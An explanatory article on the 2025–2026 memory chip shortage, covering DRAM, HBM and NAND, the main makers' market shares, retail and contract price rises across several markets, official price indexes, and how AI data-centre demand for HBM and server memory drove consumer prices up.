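# "RAMaggedon": how AI demand for memory raised laptop and smartphone prices in August 2026

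## Memory chips, their makers and the word "RAMaggedon"

In August 2026, memory for PCs and smartphones cost around five to six times as much as a year earlier, an analyst at the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce told the news agency AFP for *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026). The prices of laptops, phones and games consoles rose as a result. In June, Apple raised the price of an unchanged MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999, and Microsoft announced increases of $100 to $150 for its Xbox consoles on the same day, as Oreskovic reported in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn't dodge the memory chip 'RAM-ageddon' crisis* (2026). Memory prices rose because cloud companies, the large firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that build and run data centres, were buying so much memory for new artificial intelligence data centres that the makers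 of consumer devices had to compete for the rest.

### Memory and storage

A computer keeps data in RAM and in storage. RAM, short for random-access memory, holds whatever the processor is working on, such as open browser tabs or the document on the screen. Storage keeps files and programs after the computer is turned off. When somebody opens a document, the computer copies it from storage into RAM, because the processor can reach RAM far faster. Saving the document writes the new version back to storage. Contreras, in *The Boom of AI is Behind the Surge in RAM Prices*, compares RAM to short-term memory and adds that it lets a device run several applications at once. A computer with too little RAM slows down because it has to keep moving data to and from storage.

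Shop labels give both RAM and storage in gigabytes, and "memory" is used loosely for either. For example, the "2 terabytes of memory" in Oreskovic's account of the top Xbox model is storage.

The RAM in computers and phones is DRAM, or dynamic RAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite its contents many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. NAND flash, the chip used for storage, traps its charge behind an insulating layer and keeps it for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte. The 2026 shortage mainly involved DRAM, although NAND flash also ran short, as Windows Central reported in late 2025.

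DRAM comes in several kinds, and the differences decide which buyers compete with each other.

| Kind | What it is | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | The older standard of DRAM for PCs and servers, on the market since 2014 | Older desktops, laptops and servers, and some cheap new ones |
| DDR5 | The current standard, dating from 2020 | New desktops, many laptops, servers |
| LPDDR, or mobile DRAM | Low-power DRAM, usually soldered to the main circuit board | Phones, tablets, many thin laptops, some AI servers |
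| Server DRAM | DDR4 or DDR5 chips on modules for servers, often of a type called RDIMM | Servers in data centres and offices |
| HBM | High-bandwidth memory: DRAM chips in a stack | Beside AI processors in data centres |
| NAND flash | Storage chips, not DRAM | Solid-state drives (SSDs), phone storage, memory cards |

Everything in the table except HBM and NAND flash counts as conventional DRAM. HBM is also built from DRAM, but its chips are arranged differently. Conventional DRAM chips lie side by side on a circuit board, some distance from the processor, while USC's *DRAM Deficit* (2026) describes HBM as chips stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right next to the processor, and thousands of vertical connections through it can carry data at once. Without them, an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. HBM also takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than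 conventional DRAM.

The different kinds of memory compete for the same production lines, but they are not interchangeable once made. Geerling points out in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that HBM and some of the special modules in AI servers will not work in an ordinary PC, so a later sell-off of data-centre equipment would help home users less than past sell-offs of old servers did.

### How much a device holds, and in which unit

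In 2026, a mainstream laptop typically has 16 gigabytes of RAM, a cheap one has 8, and one for demanding work has 32 or more. Phones have somewhat less. *Why Are RAM Prices So High Right Now?* (Cooper, 2026), an explainer on the technology site Engadget, includes calculations that imply an iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes and a Samsung Galaxy S26 has 12. It gives figures of 192 to 432 gigabytes for AI processors. A chip at the upper end has as much memory as 54 iPhone 17s, and data centres install tens of thousands of such chips.

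Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells a unit called the GB300 that combines two AI processors with one general-purpose processor. According to Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The Memory Crisis*, the two AI processors share 576 gigabytes of HBM, and the general-purpose processor has another 480 gigabytes of LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones. A full rack of 36 units has about 17 terabytes of LPDDR, enough for about 1,440 Galaxy S26 phones. In Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, each general-purpose processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

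Price reports, chipmakers and traders give the capacity of a single chip in gigabits (Gb), while shop labels use gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a gigabyte is eight gigabits. A common DDR5 chip stores 16Gb, or 2GB, and a 16GB module carries eight of them.

Mistaking gigabits (Gb) for gigabytes (GB) makes memory seem eight times cheaper than it is. 3DTested gives the average spot price (the price for immediate delivery) of a 16Gb DDR5 chip as $6.84 on 20 September 2025 and $27.20 on 1 December. A 16GB module needs eight of these chips, so the cost of its chips rose from about $55 to about $218 in ten weeks, before adding the circuit board, testing and anyone's margin. Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. At that price, 16GB would cost $243, but the average includes expensive HBM and is only a rough guide to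 what a laptop maker pays.

### Three large makers and a fourth

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung had 37.8% of the market, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China was fourth with 9%, according to Counterpoint. Much smaller suppliers, such as Nanya and Winbond of Taiwan, concentrate on older types of DRAM that the three largest makers are phasing out.

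The order was the same in the second quarter, from April to June, but the gaps were different. Samsung had 39.4%, SK Hynix 24.9%, Micron 23.3% and CXMT 9.5%, according to TrendForce's ranking in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). These are all shares of revenue, so a company can gain share by selling more expensive chips without making more of them.

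Many accounts of the shortage give the three makers a larger market share than this. Contreras gives "up to 93 percent", and The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* gives about 95%. Those figures fit the second quarter of 2025, when the three makers' shares added up to 94% in the quarterly table in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year later they added up to 87%, mainly because CXMT had grown. The industry is still very concentrated, and a decision by any one of the three about what to produce affects buyers everywhere.

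### Wafers, booms and slumps

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Over several months, machines build the circuits of many hundreds of memory chips on its surface, layer by layer, and then cut the disc into separate chips. A factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month, so the industry states capacity in "wafer starts per month". In the short run, a company that wants to make more of one kind of memory has to take wafers away from another.

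Memory has long been a commodity. DDR5 modules follow industry standards, so a computer maker can replace Samsung's with Micron's and tends to buy whichever is cheaper. Most of the cost is the factory, which has to be paid for whether or not it runs, so makers have a reason to keep producing even when prices are low. New factories take years to build. When prices are high, several companies invest at once, their new plants open around the same time, and the extra chips push prices down. Companies then invest little until demand catches up with supply. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* describes decades of these booms and busts.

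The previous cycle peaked in 2021. In the third quarter of that year, DRAM sales rose 10.2% from the previous quarter to $26.57 billion, and prices were still rising, according to TrendForce figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*. Samsung had 44% of sales, SK Hynix 27.2% and Micron 22.9%. A severe slump followed in 2022 and 2023, and the three companies cut production to stop prices from falling.

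The Next Web argues that 2025 and 2026 should have been weak years too if the old pattern had held. Instead, according to TrendForce, quarterly DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, about seven times the 2021 figure. Very little of the increase came from selling more memory, as Counterpoint estimated that the volume shipped grew by only about 4%.

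Memory prices had long been falling, despite earlier booms, because engineers kept fitting more bits onto each wafer. In July 2026, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that the latest surge had returned prices to 2007 levels and called it a "historical anomaly", as TechSpot reported in *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026).

### The nickname

The name joins "RAM" to "Armageddon". It is unclear who coined the word. *RAMageddon*, a text by the consultancy Deloitte published by GamesBeat, attributes it to industry insiders and market analysts. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, was using the spelling "RAMageddon" by December 2025. In May 2026, Cambridge Dictionary (2026) defined that spelling on its blog of new words as "a severe global shortage of RAM memory chips" and gave an example from the news site TechCrunch.

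The memory shortage has several names and no standard spelling. AFP's report of 2 August used "RAMaggedon", which doubles the g in "Armageddon" instead of the d. USC uses "RAMmaggedon", Oreskovic uses "RAM-ageddon", and Cooper prefers a different word, "RAMpocalypse".

### From September 2025 to August 2026

Several entries below give contract prices. These are the prices that large buyers negotiate with a chipmaker, usually for a quarter at a time.

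- September 2025: Prices in the shops began to rise, by the account of a Hong Kong dealer in AFP's report. Samsung's contract price for a 32GB DDR5 module stood at $149.
- October 2025: On the first of the month OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, announced partnerships with Samsung and with SK, the parent group of SK Hynix, for its Stargate data-centre programme. The partners were aiming for 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, according to Capacity's *OpenAI's Stargate initiative expands to Korea with Samsung & SK* (2025). The same month SK Hynix said that it had sold all its chips for 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
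- November 2025: Samsung's price for the 32GB module reached $239, a rise of 60% in two months, a distributor told Reuters in a story carried by The Express Tribune. TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices of conventional DRAM would rise by 45–50% in the fourth quarter.
- December 2025: Micron was giving up Crucial, the brand under which it sold memory to consumers. Geerling found a 64GB kit at $650 that had earlier cost $209. Dell was planning to charge at least 15–20% more for its PCs from the middle of the month, according to TrendForce information in Windows Central.
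- February 2026: Apple, Tesla and a dozen other large companies had by now signalled that the shortage would constrain production, as Mochizuki reported in *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (2026). TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter, in I-Connect007, was a further rise of 90–95% in conventional DRAM contract prices.
- June 2026: Apple and Microsoft announced their price increases on the 25th. DRAM revenue for the quarter then ending was 59.5% higher than in the one before.
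- July 2026: CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on the 27th, and the company became the most valuable in mainland China that day.
- August 2026: A computer shop in Hong Kong had pinned articles about the shortage beside its price list, for customers who could not understand what had happened to the prices.

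## What shops and shoppers reported in August 2026

Wade Lam, manager of In-Technology Services, a small shop in Hong Kong's Wan Chai Computer Centre, told AFP that the shop had put up articles about the memory shortage for customers who "don't know what happened". AFP also interviewed another shop manager and a shopper in Hong Kong, and a PC builder visiting Tokyo, for *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*. Traders in Shenzhen and Singapore gave similar accounts that summer, saying that memory cost several times as much as in 2025 and that many customers had stopped buying. Prices of finished computers had risen much less, and official price indexes in Hong Kong and the United States hardly moved at first.

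### The AFP report

Ken Tam manages Videocom Computer, which specialises in custom-built PCs. Tam said business had halved since prices began to rise in September 2025. Sixteen gigabytes of RAM used to cost HK$300–400 and now cost HK$1,500, or about US$190. People who needed memory still bought it, but others hit what Tam called a "psychological barrier" and either waited or bought something less powerful.

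At a shopping centre in another part of the city, an investment banker named Henry Wong had added RAM to an old laptop instead of buying a new one. The old laptop then ran so smoothly that Wong no longer wanted to replace it. Even at 2026 prices, a memory module costs far less than a laptop. However, this upgrade only works on laptops with replaceable modules, and many thin models have soldered RAM.

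Charles Brousse, a Belgian graphic designer who builds PCs to order as "PC & Chill", spoke to AFP in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, while on honeymoon. Brousse said prices for RAM, graphics cards and motherboards had reached "ridiculous levels". Building machines in advance had become too expensive, so Brousse assembled parts that clients bought themselves, which left the clients with the risk of price changes. Brousse also thought the shortage was pushing people away from desktops, which can last up to a decade, and towards cheap laptops that they would replace more often.

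AFP attributed the shortage to chipmakers switching to HBM for data centres. James Zhao, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that CXMT still trailed the leading makers in the most advanced technology, but that tight supply could help it in conventional memory. Carmakers also faced higher costs for in-vehicle computer systems, which AFP warned could soon raise new car prices.

Many news sites republished the AFP story, not always accurately. Euronews's edited version, *AI demand keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (Barnes, 2026), replaced AFP's "articles" with "products on display", so Lam seems to be using the goods on the shelves to explain the shortage to customers.

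### Shenzhen and Singapore

A few weeks before AFP's visit, several technology companies announced price increases. On 30 June, TVB News' *Experts warn computer chip price surges to continue* (2026) described shoppers at a computer centre in Hong Kong's Sham Shui Po district who hoped to stock up before the increases took effect.

Deng (2026), in *In China's electronics hub, a memory chip crisis is hitting consumers hard*, reported on 12 July that the price of memory products in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei wholesale market had tripled in a year. The article's subheading refers to a "fivefold jump" in the cost of key memory products. That matches what one vendor, surnamed Ye, told Deng about some products, so threefold is the better figure for the market as a whole. Another trader, Cai, who assembles computers for gamers and companies, said memory and solid-state drives now added more to the cost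 of a PC than any other part. Only customers who urgently needed a computer were paying the higher prices. Ye added that traders who had stockpiled memory the year before had made a fortune.

The most detailed figures come from Singapore. *Singapore PC prices surge as growing AI infrastructure competes for components* (Chee, 2026), published on 13 September, combines data on whole computers from the market research firm IDC with The Straits Times's own price checks at Sim Lim Square, a technology mall. IDC compared average prices in the second quarter of 2026 with those of a year earlier, while the newspaper compared prices in August 2026 with those in August 2025.

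| Product | 2025 price (S$) | 2026 price (S$) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Windows laptop (IDC) | about 1,300 | 1,650 | 26% |
| Regular desktop (IDC) | about 1,100 | 1,410 | 28% |
| Gaming desktop (IDC) | 1,330 | about 1,860 | 39% |
| Gaming laptop (IDC) | 2,460 | 2,890 | 17% |
| 32GB of DDR5 RAM (shop check) | 195 | 763 | 291% |
| 1TB solid-state drive (shop check) | 149 | 328 | 120% |
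| 4TB hard disk (shop check) | 205 | 336 | 64% |
| Nvidia 5060-series graphics card, 8GB (shop check) | 572 | 824 | 44% |

IDC said PC prices in Singapore rose by "up to" 40%, though the article's summary gives the rise as about 40%. Only gaming desktops came close to that figure. The price of a typical laptop, with 16GB of RAM and a 512GB drive, rose by about a quarter. Gaming laptop prices rose least, partly because sellers were discounting some models to clear old stock.

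Four retailers at Sim Lim Square told Chee that their PC sales were 20% to 80% lower than in 2025. John Soroya, who owns the worst-hit shop, R Zech Laptop, said that it sometimes could not cover its rent. The shop sells new and refurbished computers. Another retailer, Fuwell, was relying on companies and regular customers. Bryan Fun, a sales assistant at Bizgram, said that some buyers had paid high prices two or three months earlier because they feared that computers would get even more expensive, but by September people were waiting in the hope that prices would fall in 2027. Suppliers had told Fun that motherboard prices were going up by about 10% that month.

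Singapore's repair shops had been losing business since at least March, when *Global AI boom takes its toll on Singapore's chip sector* (Fok, 2026) reported that RAM prices had risen by as much as 500%. Customers were putting off upgrades, and traders were keeping little stock because prices were volatile.

### Price records from online shops

People who build or upgrade their own PCs usually buy RAM as a kit, which is a package of modules, often two. Tom's Hardware, a site that covers PC components, reported in *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400* that the price of 32GB of DDR5-6000 (6000 is a speed rating) had reached $400. By mid-October it was $449.97, according to Warwick (2026) in *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*, on the same site.

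In September, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) of the PC hardware reviewer Gamers Nexus reported in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that a 64GB DDR5-6000 kit cost $1,300–1,400 on average, up from $240 a year earlier. They averaged prices from a sample of product listings for each type of part and compared them with the averages from September 2025. Prices had risen by 363% for 32GB DDR5 kits, 294% for 32GB kits of the older DDR4, and 137% or 183% for 2TB solid-state drives, depending on the type of connection.

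The article lists the products in its samples, so readers can check them. The averages are based on asking prices, and a kit that hardly anyone buys can count as much as a popular one, so they don't show what most people paid. Burke and colleagues also compare the prices of individual products with what they paid in 2024. That year they bought 128GB of memory for an editing machine for $1,060. In 2026 the same product was no longer on sale, and a third-party seller wanted $6,800 for something similar. A 4TB Samsung drive had gone from $390 to $1,100. Burke and colleagues give this increase as 254%, but the two prices work out at 182%.

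### Why the figures differ

In the reports, memory prices rose to between three and six times their old level. Some reports give the increase as a percentage, which is easy to misread. A 363% rise makes a price 4.6 times as high as before, and a 500% rise makes it six times as high. The table converts all the figures to multiples of the old price.

| Source | Product | Period | New price ÷ old price |
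|---|---|---|---|
| Tam, in AFP's report | 16GB of RAM, Hong Kong | Before September 2025 to August 2026 | 3.75–5 |
| TrendForce, in AFP's report | Memory for PCs and smartphones | Year to August 2026 | 5–6 |
| Deng | Memory products, Shenzhen | Year to July 2026 | 3, and 5 for some products |
| Chee | 32GB of DDR5, Singapore | August 2025 to August 2026 | 3.9 |
| Burke and colleagues | 32GB DDR4 kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 3.9 |
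| Burke and colleagues | 32GB DDR5 kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 4.6 |
| Burke and colleagues | 64GB DDR5-6000 kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 5.4–5.8 |

The spread is partly due to differences between the products. In the Gamers Nexus samples, DDR5 rose more than DDR4, and 64GB kits rose more than 32GB ones. Deng's threefold figure covers "memory products", which in Huaqiangbei may well include solid-state drives, and these rose less than RAM everywhere. Tam gave the capacity of the RAM but not its generation or speed. At the exchange rate in the Singapore version of AFP's story (HK$300 to S$49), Tam's 16GB cost about S$245, while half of a 32GB kit at Sim Lim Square cost about S$380, so the two shops were probably not selling quite the same product.

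The starting date can matter even more. Overclock3D's *It's getting worse* (2026) tracks the British price of a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit from Crucial through the first winter of the shortage. The kit cost £79 on 18 September 2025, £129 on 17 November, £226 on 16 December and £351 on 12 January 2026. The January price is 4.4 times the September one, 2.7 times the November one and 1.6 times the mid-December one. Most of the figures in the table start in August or September 2025, so they include the whole rise. A shopper who first looked at prices at Christmas would have seen a much smaller rise.

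Overclock3D's figures also suggest that most of the rise in shop prices came early. By January, the British kit had risen almost as much as the average 32GB DDR5 kit in the Gamers Nexus sample had by September.

Retail prices did not closely follow what chipmakers charged. In spring 2026, PC Gamer's *TrendForce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen sharply* reported that retail prices had dropped in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices stayed stable. TrendForce linked the drop partly to debate over whether TurboQuant, a Google technique for running AI models with less memory, would weaken demand. PC Gamer found some kits below their peak prices at the usual online shops, but was not convinced that prices in general were coming down.

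This may explain why TrendForce's multiple is higher than Tam's. AFP does not specify which kind of price the TrendForce analyst meant, but the firm mainly tracks what device makers and traders pay for chips. The price of a retail kit also covers a circuit board, assembly, packaging, shipping and the shop's margin, and these costs did not rise fivefold. If chips account for $60 of an $80 kit, and their price rises to 5.5 times its old level while the other costs stay the same, the kit goes up to $350, or 4.4 times its old price. A shop that still has older stock can also charge less for a while.

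The same arithmetic shows why the prices of whole computers rose much less than the price of memory. In August 2025, half of a 32GB kit in Singapore cost about S$98, or 7.5% of the price of a S$1,300 laptop. A year later it cost about S$382. The difference of S$284 would raise the laptop's price by 22%. Half the increase on a 1TB drive adds another S$90, for a total of about S$374. IDC's average laptop price rose by S$350. The method is too rough to expect such a close match, since laptop makers do not pay shop prices and IDC's figures are from a few months earlier. Still, a fourfold rise in the price of memory is consistent with a 26% rise in the price of a laptop.

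### What shop interviews can establish

Tam's RAM prices are good evidence of what a Hong Kong shop was charging. They also fit prices elsewhere, since Tam's price of US$190 for 16GB was close to half the $400 that Tom's Hardware had found for 32GB. The interviews also show how people responded to the prices, which no price index records. Some waited, some upgraded an old machine and some bought early out of fear.

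The shops' reports are weaker evidence of how far sales fell. "Halved" is Tam's estimate, and it could refer to customers, machines or revenue. The four Singapore shops reported falls ranging from 20% to 80%, which is too wide a range to give a reliable average. Shops that sell parts and custom PCs were also more exposed than most, because their customers see the price of the RAM separately, while a buyer of a finished laptop sees only the total. Some people who rushed to buy in June would otherwise have bought in August or September, so their early purchases may explain part of the later slump. The Singapore retailers also blamed a weak economy and global tensions.

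Cai and Ye both expected prices to keep rising, but traders' predictions deserve more caution because a trader with stock to sell has a reason to tell customers that prices will rise.

Nor can a shopkeeper see why the wholesale price has gone up. Lam was relying on the same news articles as everyone else.

### Official price indexes

Statistics offices collect prices from many shops every month, so their figures are a useful check on the interviews. The Hong Kong government's *Inflation at 1.7% in July* (2026) lists durable goods among the few categories that were cheaper than a year earlier. Durable goods were then 0.8% more expensive than a year earlier in August and 1.1% more expensive in September, according to Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Annual Inflation Eases in July* (2026). These figures do not contradict Tam, because the category also includes furniture and household appliances,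 and memory modules are a tiny part of it.

The United States has a separate price index for computers, which was 3.9% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Nearly all of that increase came between June and July, when prices rose 3.5%. The index has no breakdown by brand, but the jump came just after Apple raised its prices in late June.

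Before that, the shortage had little visible effect on the index, which fell by 4% between September and December 2025, based on the levels in *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Over the same months, the price of Overclock3D's British memory kit roughly quadrupled.

The index is very different from a measure of RAM prices. It covers desktops, laptops, tablets, monitors, printers, mice and smart speakers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*. To adjust for quality when a new model replaces an old one, the bureau estimates the value of any difference in components, including the type and amount of RAM, and subtracts that value from the price change. It updates the component prices every month.

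When a new laptop has more RAM than the one it replaces, expensive memory reduces the price increase that the bureau records. Suppose a $1,150 laptop with 24GB of RAM replaces a $1,000 one with 16GB. If the extra 8GB is worth $25, the bureau records an increase of $125. If memory has become four times as expensive, the extra 8GB is worth $100 and the recorded increase is only $50, although the shopper still pays $1,150. If a maker cuts the RAM and keeps the price the same, the bureau records an increase even though the shopper pays no more. When the price of an unchanged model rises, as with Apple's MacBook Pro, the index normally includes the full increase.

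The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of computer prices rose 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October. Including July's increase, prices were about 9.5% higher in October than in June. The bureau has no annual comparison for October because it has no figures for October 2025, when the US government was shut down.

The smartphone index, by contrast, was 10.9% lower in July than a year earlier, and it hardly changed overall between July and October. In August, CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* (2026) nevertheless cited analysts who thought AI investment was raising the cost of smartphones. The analysts could still be right, since the index might have fallen further without the shortage.

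The increase in computer prices looks more unusual against the longer trend. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis studied a broader group of goods, video and information-processing equipment, and The News International covered their study in *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). Prices in this group fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, but in July 2026 they were up 12.2%. The economists attributed more of this increase to AI demand than to import tariffs, which gives the explanation on Lam's wall some support from outside the computer trade. At the old rate, equipment that cost $1,000 one year would have cost $935 the next. Instead it cost $1,122, a fifth more than buyers might have expected.

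## How AI data centres took memory production from consumer devices

AFP attributed the shortage to chipmakers switching to HBM for data centres, which left less ordinary memory for everyone else. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026), written for the financial information company S&P Global in January, gave much the same account. This explanation is correct but incomplete. HBM did take a growing share of chipmakers' wafers, but cloud companies were also buying far more of the DDR5 used in ordinary servers, and by early 2026 chipmakers earned more from a wafer of that memory than from a wafer of HBM.

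### Why HBM takes so many wafers

In March 2024, well before the shortage, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, warned investors that growing HBM production would limit the supply of other memory. He said in Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) that, across the industry, HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Most of the AI processors that Nvidia sold in 2025 use HBM3E.

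Micron repeated the figure in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists Micron's reasons as the chips' design, their packaging and the difficulty of making them.

An HBM die (a single chip cut from the wafer) is larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, so fewer fit on each wafer. To deliver a lot of data at once, an HBM3E die has 128 separate banks of memory cells and an HBM4 die has 256, while a typical DDR5 die has 32. The circuits that run the extra banks take up space, as do the vertical connections through the die.

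The maker then stacks the dies, often 12, on a base die that passes signals to the processor and adds no capacity. Stacking lowers the yield (the share of finished products that work) because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a stack of 12 had a 99% chance of working and bonding properly, only 89% of the stacks would work. Each failed stack would also waste its good dies, whereas a faulty DDR5 chip can be discarded on its own. HBM4 is even harder to make, partly because SK Hynix and Samsung chose a more complex base die for it. I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* reported that Samsung and Micron still had to improve their yields.

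The ratio has been rising. In May 2026, Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three and said that it increases with each generation, as Otto reported in *Micron* (2026). TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that in August another Micron executive, Sumit Sadana, put it at three to one for HBM3E. Sadana expected nearly four to one as the company moves through HBM4 to HBM4E, due in 2027, so HBM4 is somewhere between the two.

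All of these figures come from Micron, which has an interest in persuading investors that memory will stay scarce. TrendForce's estimates of how the three largest makers use their wafers, from *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), offer a rough check. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM |
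|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

These ratios are a little lower than Micron's. One likely reason is that "other DRAM" includes older kinds such as DDR4, which fit fewer bits on a wafer than DDR5.

### Colossus in iPhones

Cooper's explainer for Engadget converts the memory of one data-centre complex into phones. Colossus, in Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Cooper puts its HBM at 112,005,000 gigabytes, as much memory as 14 million iPhones with 8 gigabytes each. The following numbers give exactly that total:

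| AI processors | HBM in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Nvidia's older H100 and H200) | 117.5GB | 3,525,000GB |
| 520,000 | 192GB | 99,840,000GB |
| 30,000 | 288GB | 8,640,000GB |
| **580,000** | | **112,005,000GB** |

The 117.5 gigabytes is the midpoint between an H100 with 94 gigabytes and an H200 with 141. Dividing the total by eight gives 14,000,625 phones. The processors in the calculation add up to 580,000, but Cooper says Colossus has 555,000. Using 555,000 processors with the same average capacity would give 13.4 million phones, so the error makes little difference.

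The comparison also omits the wafer ratio, which matters more. Colossus holds as much memory as 14 million iPhones, but by Micron's ratio, each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5. The wafers used for Colossus's HBM could therefore have produced 336 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 42 million iPhones. This is still only an illustration, because iPhones use LPDDR rather than DDR5 and xAI bought the processors over several years. The phone industry sells more than a billion phones a year, so one company's data centres displaced at most about 4% of a year's supply.

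Cooper's count was also soon out of date. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that by late September the company, now called SpaceXAI, was adding 660,000 AI processors and approaching a total of 1.44 million. At the average capacity in Cooper's calculation, that many processors would displace enough memory for 104 million iPhones.

### The other memory in a data centre

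Cooper's calculation covers only HBM, but Nvidia also competes directly with phone makers for LPDDR. If the 550,000 newer processors in Colossus all came in Nvidia's GB300 units, which have 480 gigabytes of LPDDR for every two AI processors, the units would contain another 132 million gigabytes of memory. That is more than all the HBM in the table, and enough for 16.5 million iPhones.

AI agents have also increased demand for general-purpose servers, which need memory too. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening files and running code. The model runs on AI processors, but much of the other work runs on general-purpose processors with their own DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from about one general-purpose processor for every four AI processors towards equal numbers. TrendForce noted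 in May that Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two.

Cloud companies also stockpiled memory. TrendForce dates the start of the shortage to the third quarter of 2025, when companies installed more AI servers than expected and the largest cloud companies responded by stocking up on DDR5 and planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of server processors slowed server assembly, and DRAM piled up at American cloud companies, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). At least some of the memory that consumers were missing was therefore in storage rather than in working servers. The cloud companies kept buying because they expected an even tighter market in 2027. TrendForce forecast that the supply of server modules would grow by only 15–20% that year.

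Finally, data centres store their files on solid-state drives. Orders from North American cloud companies were pushing up server drive prices by 53–58% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026).

### Was it a pivot to HBM?

Chipmakers' pursuit of higher profits in HBM doesn't fully explain the shortage, because HBM was more profitable than DDR5 only at first. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). HBM3E needs about three times as many wafers for the same capacity, so each wafer brought in more money as HBM3E. But if the price of DDR5 doubles while that of HBM stays the same, HBM costs only about twice as much per gigabyte, and the same wafer brings in more as DDR5.

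On 29 October 2025, TrendForce forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, it reported that a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules had overtaken a wafer of HBM in both revenue and profitability in the first quarter. HBM fell behind because its makers agree prices with buyers once a year, while the price of DDR5 can rise every quarter. According to TrendForce, buyers still had more bargaining power when Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, and the first prices for HBM3E were well below those of 2025.

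The memory makers' results fit this account. SK Hynix, whose output had the largest proportion of HBM, increased its DRAM revenue by 37.9% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 63.4% for Samsung and 65.5% for Micron. TrendForce explains in *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* that SK Hynix's average price rose less because of its high proportion of HBM, while Micron prioritised expensive server DRAM.

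Server modules also use more production capacity than HBM does. TrendForce expected the two together to make up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). HBM accounts for about 9%, which leaves roughly 42% for server modules. If a wafer of server modules holds as many bits as the average wafer of conventional DRAM, server modules take about 36% of wafers and HBM takes 22%. The remaining 42% of wafers go to everything else, including phones, PCs, consoles, cars and the LPDDR in AI servers. Not all server modules go into AI data centres, because banks, universities and web hosts also buy servers, as they did long before the AI boom.

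The HBM explanation also fits NAND flash poorly. NAND production lines use different equipment from DRAM lines, so HBM does not take wafers from them directly. Yet the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that NAND revenue would rise by 372% in 2026, compared with 247% for DRAM. Orders for server drives explain the forecast growth in NAND revenue better than HBM does.

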